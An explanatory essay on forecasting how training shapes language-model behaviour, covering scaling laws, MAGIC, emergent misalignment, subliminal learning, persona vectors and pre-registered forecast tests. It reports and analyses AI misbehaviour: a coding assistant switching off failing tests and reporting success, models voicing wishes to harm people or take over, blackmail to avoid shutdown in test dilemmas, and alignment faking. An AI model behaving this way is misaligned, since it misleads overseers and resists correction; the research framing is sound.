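Most people want a language model for *downstream* tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs, and forecasts of performance on these tasks are less reliable than forecasts of the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to link performance to the loss. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse as the loss improved.

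The way we score a task explains some of the jumps. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model's accuracy on each step rises steadily with scale:

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The last column shows almost no change and then a rapid improvement, which someone who tracked single steps could have predicted. Better scoring doesn't always help, though. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a more recent review of the evidence, notes that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

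The trends also depend on choices that seem minor. Lourie and colleagues compared how well models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of web text, did on a question-answering task. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to when it was measured on program code. On another task, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

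Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods may overcome the difficulty of making downstream forecasts, and their evidence comes from two existing sets of models. A missing trend can also come from a flaw in the experiment. In the second study, one task showed no trend only because the models were too similar in loss, and a trend appeared across a wider range of losses.

It may be more reliable to forecast in two steps, first predicting the loss and then using other models to find out what a model with that loss can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports the second step. They found that models with the same pretraining loss had the same capabilities, even when they differed in size, design or training settings, as long as they were pretrained on the same data.

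That condition matters for alignment because developers often want to change the data. A company choosing between two sets of pretraining data can't assume that equal loss means equal capability, so the forecast is least reliable for this choice, where it would be most useful.

### Forecasting a change to a known run

Other methods start from the data and predict a single output. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues introduced *datamodels*, which predict how a network trained on a given part of the data will respond to one test input. They trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random parts of the same collection and, for each test input, fitted a simple formula that adds up a contribution from every training example. Evaluating the formula takes almost no time, but no company could train a large language model hundreds of thousands of times to obtain one.

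A datamodel predicts an average over training runs. If a new run's random choices are unknown, no method based on the data alone can predict how that run will differ from the average. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore asked instead how one particular model would have behaved if its training data had been different but everything else, including the starting weights and the order of the data, had stayed the same.

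The MAGIC method works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in the importance of each training example. The forecast assumes that larger changes have proportional effects, and that the effects of several changes add up.

The unit with two weights is small enough to do this by hand. It starts with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and takes one step on each of its two examples, which leaves the weights at 0.531 and −0.02. For a test input of 1 and 1, it outputs 0.511. If we multiply the loss on the first example by *a* and the loss on the second by *b*, the output is

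$$(0.5 + 0.09a)(1 - 0.1b) - 0.2 + 0.18a$$

At *a* = *b* = 1, this rises by 0.261 per unit of *a* and falls by 0.059 per unit of *b*. These two slopes give a forecast for every way of removing examples:

| Examples removed | Forecast output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Both | 0.309 | 0.300 |

The last forecast is slightly off because the effect of one example depends on whether the other is present. In a real run with many examples and steps, even the effect of removing one example may not be exactly proportional.

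MAGIC did very well when Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data. For an image classifier, its forecasts of the loss on individual test images had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the forecasts put all the altered datasets in the right order.) For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97. The forecasts became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected from a method that adds up separate effects.

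For each test input, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That one calculation gives forecasts for every possible subset of the training data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). With 50,000 training images, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to remove 1% of them. But forecasts for 1,000 test inputs would take the compute of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, so MAGIC is best for a few outputs that someone cares about a great deal.

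Changing one weight by 0.1% can change 5% of a classifier's answers. MAGIC works despite this sensitivity, but it needs *smooth* training, in which a small change to the data has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training methods aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that making them smooth often takes some work. One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that training is most sensitive at the very beginning. However, the forecast then leaves out the effect of the data used in those first steps.

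MAGIC's calculation can't begin until the original run has been carried out, so it doesn't refute the claim that a new run is hard to forecast. The company could use it after the three months of training to find out which examples made the assistant give a particular answer, but couldn't use it before training to predict that answer. Averaging MAGIC's forecasts over several runs with different random choices would give a forecast for a new run on slightly different data, but would require all those runs and calculations.

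### What a good loss forecast leaves open

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, which rare behaviours hardly affect. People often cite the success of these laws as evidence that AI companies can predict what their models will do, but it doesn't show that the companies can predict rare behaviours.

Suppose the coding assistant will get 5% of its tasks wrong, and the company's forecast is 5%, give or take two points. If the assistant also switched off failing tests in 1 task in 500, and all of those tasks counted as errors, the error rate would be at most 5.2%. The forecast would still be correct, even with a tolerance of half a point. If the evaluation counts a task as solved whenever the tests report success, switching them off could lower the measured error rate.

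A property can also vary widely between runs when average accuracy doesn't. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives an example from image classification. A classifier is *certifiably robust* on an image if a program can prove that no sufficiently small change to the image would alter its answer. Across ten runs that differed only in their random choices, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst runs. The paper compares this with an earlier study of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, in which 50 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%. The two studies used different networks and data, but such a large difference in spread is a good reason to measure each property separately.

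You can catch the mistake by asking whether the quantity you now want to know could change while the quantity in the forecast's track record stayed within its tolerance. If it could, the track record doesn't cover the new quantity.

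## Forecasting what behaviour a model will learn

The company with the coding assistant still needs a yes-or-no forecast of whether the assistant will switch off failing tests on a live server in more than 1 case in 1,000. The forecast can be wrong at most 1 time in 20. Forecasting this behaviour is easier than forecasting the exact weights, but two things make it harder than forecasting the average error. First, the behaviour may be rare. Even with the finished model, testers would have to see about 3,000 such cases without one switched-off test to be 95% sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Second, several rules may fit the training data, and what the assistant does on the server depends on which one it learns.

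A single learned rule determines what a model does in many situations. An assistant that has learned "get the tests to report success" will switch tests off in many situations, while one that has learned "make the code work" will do so in hardly any. Averaging over more situations therefore doesn't make the forecast steadier, although it did for the image classifier, whose mistakes were nearly independent. But a forecaster who can find out which rule training will produce can predict the behaviour in all of those situations.

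### Two units that agree in training

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that networks can match in training and differ elsewhere, and the unit with two weights shows how. Suppose it scores finished programming tasks. Its first input is 1 if the code works and 0 if not, and its second is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if not. In training, both inputs always equal the correct score, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

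| Starting weights | Weights after training | Score in training | Score for broken code with the tests switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.2 | 0.85, 0.15 | Always correct | 0.15 |
| −0.2, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.85 | Always correct | 0.85 |

Because the inputs are equal, every update changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at 0.7. A forecaster can work out the last column with a little arithmetic if they know the starting weights, but not if they have only the training data or only a forecast of the loss.

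Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two language models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand. Fine-tuning starts from weights that are far from random, so a forecaster can examine the model before the run begins.

Theory offers some help when the candidate solutions don't fit equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory to compare a simple solution with a more complex one that has a slightly lower loss. An idealised learner, which weighs up all possible weights, prefers the simple solution as long as

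$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, Δλ is the difference in complexity and Δℓ is the difference in loss per example. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.001, the preference switches to the more complex solution at about 117,000 examples. With less data, the learner ends up with the simple solution, which could be the unwanted one. SGD is not this idealised learner, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one in the same way. A forecaster would also have to know both solutions in advance, and nobody knows them for a coding assistant.

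### Insecure code and a fondness for owls

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model's answers to questions about unrelated subjects sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training like this.

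Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) note that emergent misalignment was discovered by accident. Before publishing the discovery, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. These ratings are weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because the researchers didn't have to assign probabilities.

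The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only two showed it in both runs, and three showed it in only one of the two.

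In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, which looks even stranger. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although a reader could find nothing about owls in the lists. The trait generally didn't pass between models with different base models.

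Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious, and for a unit like the one above the proof takes one line. Let a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and let training change the teacher's weights by *d*. The student then takes one step of SGD to match the teacher's output on some input *x*. Its output is off by *d·x*, so the step changes its weights by 2η(*d·x*)*x*. The product of this change with *d* measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

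$$2\eta\,(d\cdot x)^2$$

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input can't move the student the opposite way. Networks with many layers behave similarly when the changes are small. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the error is no longer *d·x* and the argument fails, which fits the experiment. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, so it wouldn't have predicted the 60%, but someone could have done this calculation by hand before the experiment.

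Such surprises show only that people's expectations, and the theories behind them, were poor. People sometimes cite them as evidence that nobody can forecast training without running it, but the argument from universality requires that every method that uses less computing than the run fails. Experts' astonishment alone doesn't test any method. We would also need to know which method failed and how much computing it had.

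By October 2026, researchers were producing emergent misalignment on purpose. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, respectively. When prompted on other subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

### Forecasts from the model's own activations

Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. To get a vector for "evil", they ran a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be good, and took the average difference in its activations, the numbers its units output. Without any training, they could then use the vector to score responses and forecast how fine-tuning on a dataset would change the model. If the dataset's responses average 3.0 and the model's own responses to the same prompts average 0.5, the forecast is that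 fine-tuning will make the model more evil. If both average 0.5, the forecast is little change.

The correlations usually quoted for persona vectors, 0.76 to 0.97, are between how strongly a model shows a trait and how far it has shifted along the vector. Because that shift is measured after fine-tuning, the correlations are evidence that the vector tracks the trait, but they don't measure how well the trait can be predicted before fine-tuning.

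Li, Dai and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to forecast which prompts would draw misaligned answers afterwards. They averaged the activations for the prompts in a harmful dataset, then measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

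The correlation of −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using whichever layer of the network gave the best result. A forecaster couldn't have known which layer that would be, though many layers gave a clear correlation. The method also ranks prompts for datasets already known to cause misalignment, and doesn't forecast whether a new dataset will cause it.

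A probe made for one dataset may also fail on another. In one model, Li, Dai and colleagues compared the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The cosine for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The team concludes that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona, which is how many researchers had explained it.

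The argument from universality doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because a probe that gives the right answer with less computation than the training run is a shortcut even if nobody knows why it works.

### Five thousand forecasts of misbehaviour

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask nearly the question the company needs answered: given a model, a dataset and a type of misbehaviour, such as flattery, will fine-tuning the model on the dataset increase that misbehaviour more than harmless fine-tuning would? They assembled over 5,000 such questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour. To get the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per type of misbehaviour, each with exactly one bad option.

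Their best forecaster puts four numbers into a simple formula:

- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier runs
- how coherently the data exhibit it, as rated by a language model that reads a sample
- the highest such rating for any of the misbehaviours
- how often the model picks the bad option before fine-tuning

The formula relies mainly on the third number, which fits the finding that one kind of bad data can cause many kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with datasets that were not used in the fitting. The score below is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case.

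| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned, forecasting itself | 0.448 |
| Guessing | 0.5 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A language model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| The four-number formula | 0.801 |

So forecasting well above chance is possible without using the model's weights, but it isn't yet accurate enough for the company. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, the formula was right 69.7% of the time, so it was wrong about 3 times in 10 rather than 1 in 20. Its average squared error (the Brier score) was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The formula improves on that by about a fifth. A forecast like this could help the company rank candidate datasets before paying for a training run, but it would still have to test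 the finished model.

The outcomes were also answers to multiple-choice questions, not actions on a server. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to delete suspicious examples from a real dataset, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. It is also uncertain whether forecasting saves much computing, because fine-tuning on 1,000 examples takes little of it. A forecaster that reads the data would have found nothing wrong with the lists of numbers in the owl experiment.

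Giving a forecaster more information can make its forecasts worse. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast the final loss of half-finished fine-tuning runs. One run had a loss of 0.625 at the cut-off and finished at 0.526. Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.535 from the loss curve alone, but 0.210 when it also had a full description of the run. On similar runs, it cited memorisation or overfitting in nearly all its explanations, a plausible mechanism whose effect it greatly overestimated. Plausible explanations are even easier to come up with when forecasting behaviour.

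### Which alignment training carries over

Developers also need to forecast how far *good* behaviour will spread. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then tried several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
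|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also gives its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the data most like the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on the advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The obvious forecast would have been that the data most like the test would work best. The result also depended heavily on how the advice data were made. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrites each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), the rate was 19%.

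This seems to conflict with Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that training has more effect on prompts closer to the data. But they compared different prompts for the same dataset, whereas Kutasov and colleagues compared different datasets on the same tests. Both findings can be true if closeness to the data determines where training has an effect and the content of the responses determines what the effect is.

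Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training, on dilemmas similar to the tests, lowered misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) reports notable cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Lindsey also says the team needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

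Alignment training carries over in some cases but not others, so a forecaster has to tell them apart. Kutasov and colleagues mostly did this by training and testing many variants, and they say that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict the methods' behaviour in new settings. Still, testing variants on a short run can sometimes stand in for a long one. For example, the gains from their constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

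### Short fine-tuning runs and long training

A sceptic can accept these results but object that they come from small fine-tuning runs, while the company's run lasts three months and may include reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and say that other kinds of training remain untested.

Emergent misalignment supports the sceptic's view. The two open models that showed it consistently in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment both had more than 200 billion weights, so a pilot run on a small model would probably have missed it. It also appeared late. After 8 of 40 steps in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code, but its broader behaviour had not yet measurably changed.

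Later training can also reverse what earlier training did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment too, and that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. A forecast for one stage of training may therefore not hold after the next. In the worst case for a forecaster, two models match in training, but one is aligned and the other pretends to be until it is in use. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) calls this the classic example of such a match.

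There is some evidence against this, since the formula of Chen and colleagues did about as well on the five stronger models as it did when they split the models at random. Still, those five are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the sceptic is right that nobody has shown that such forecasts work for long training of the most capable systems. But this lack of evidence is no reason to think that a forecast would take as much computing as the run, so it does not support the argument from universality.

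### What a fair test would record before training

To find out whether the sceptic is right, somebody has to make forecasts before long runs and score them afterwards. For the coding assistant, the record might look like this:

| Recorded before training | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and threshold | Switches off a failing test on a live server and reports success in more than 1 case in 1,000 |
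| Forecast | 12% probability |
| Test cases | 10,000 cases by people who haven't seen the forecast, kept sealed until the run ends |
| Method | A frozen copy of the forecasting program, including which layer it reads |
| Computing allowed | 1% of the run |
| Simple rivals | The rate in earlier assistants, the rate in this model before training, and the result of a small pilot run |

The test cases have to be fixed in advance because choosing them afterwards can change the result substantially, as it did for emergent misalignment, where the rate rose from 6% to 20%. Comparing the method with the simple alternatives shows whether it improves the forecasts. If the behaviour is rare, a forecaster who always says "no" will nearly always be right, so the test also needs runs in which the behaviour appears. Those runs should use new datasets, because a language model that has read about emergent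 misalignment can forecast it by recognising the insecure code, without being able to forecast anything else.

A fixed list of behaviours would have missed emergent misalignment, because nobody was looking for it. Forecasters should therefore also predict changes that nobody has asked about. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a useful example of how to do this, prompting a language model to read a dataset and predict how fine-tuning on it will change behaviour. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and must point to a concrete feature of the data.

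Testers should compare the forecast with the assistant's behaviour in real use as well as in the sealed cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so tests can rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate, which matters for a forecast with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

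Showing with 95% confidence that a forecasting method is wrong at most 1 time in 20 takes 59 correct forecasts in a row. No company will carry out 59 three-month runs to get them, so most of the evidence will have to come from shorter runs, with a few long ones to check whether the method stays accurate. Forecasting many behaviours in each run adds less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. A single learned rule can determine several behaviours, so 16 correct forecasts about one model may provide little more evidence than one.
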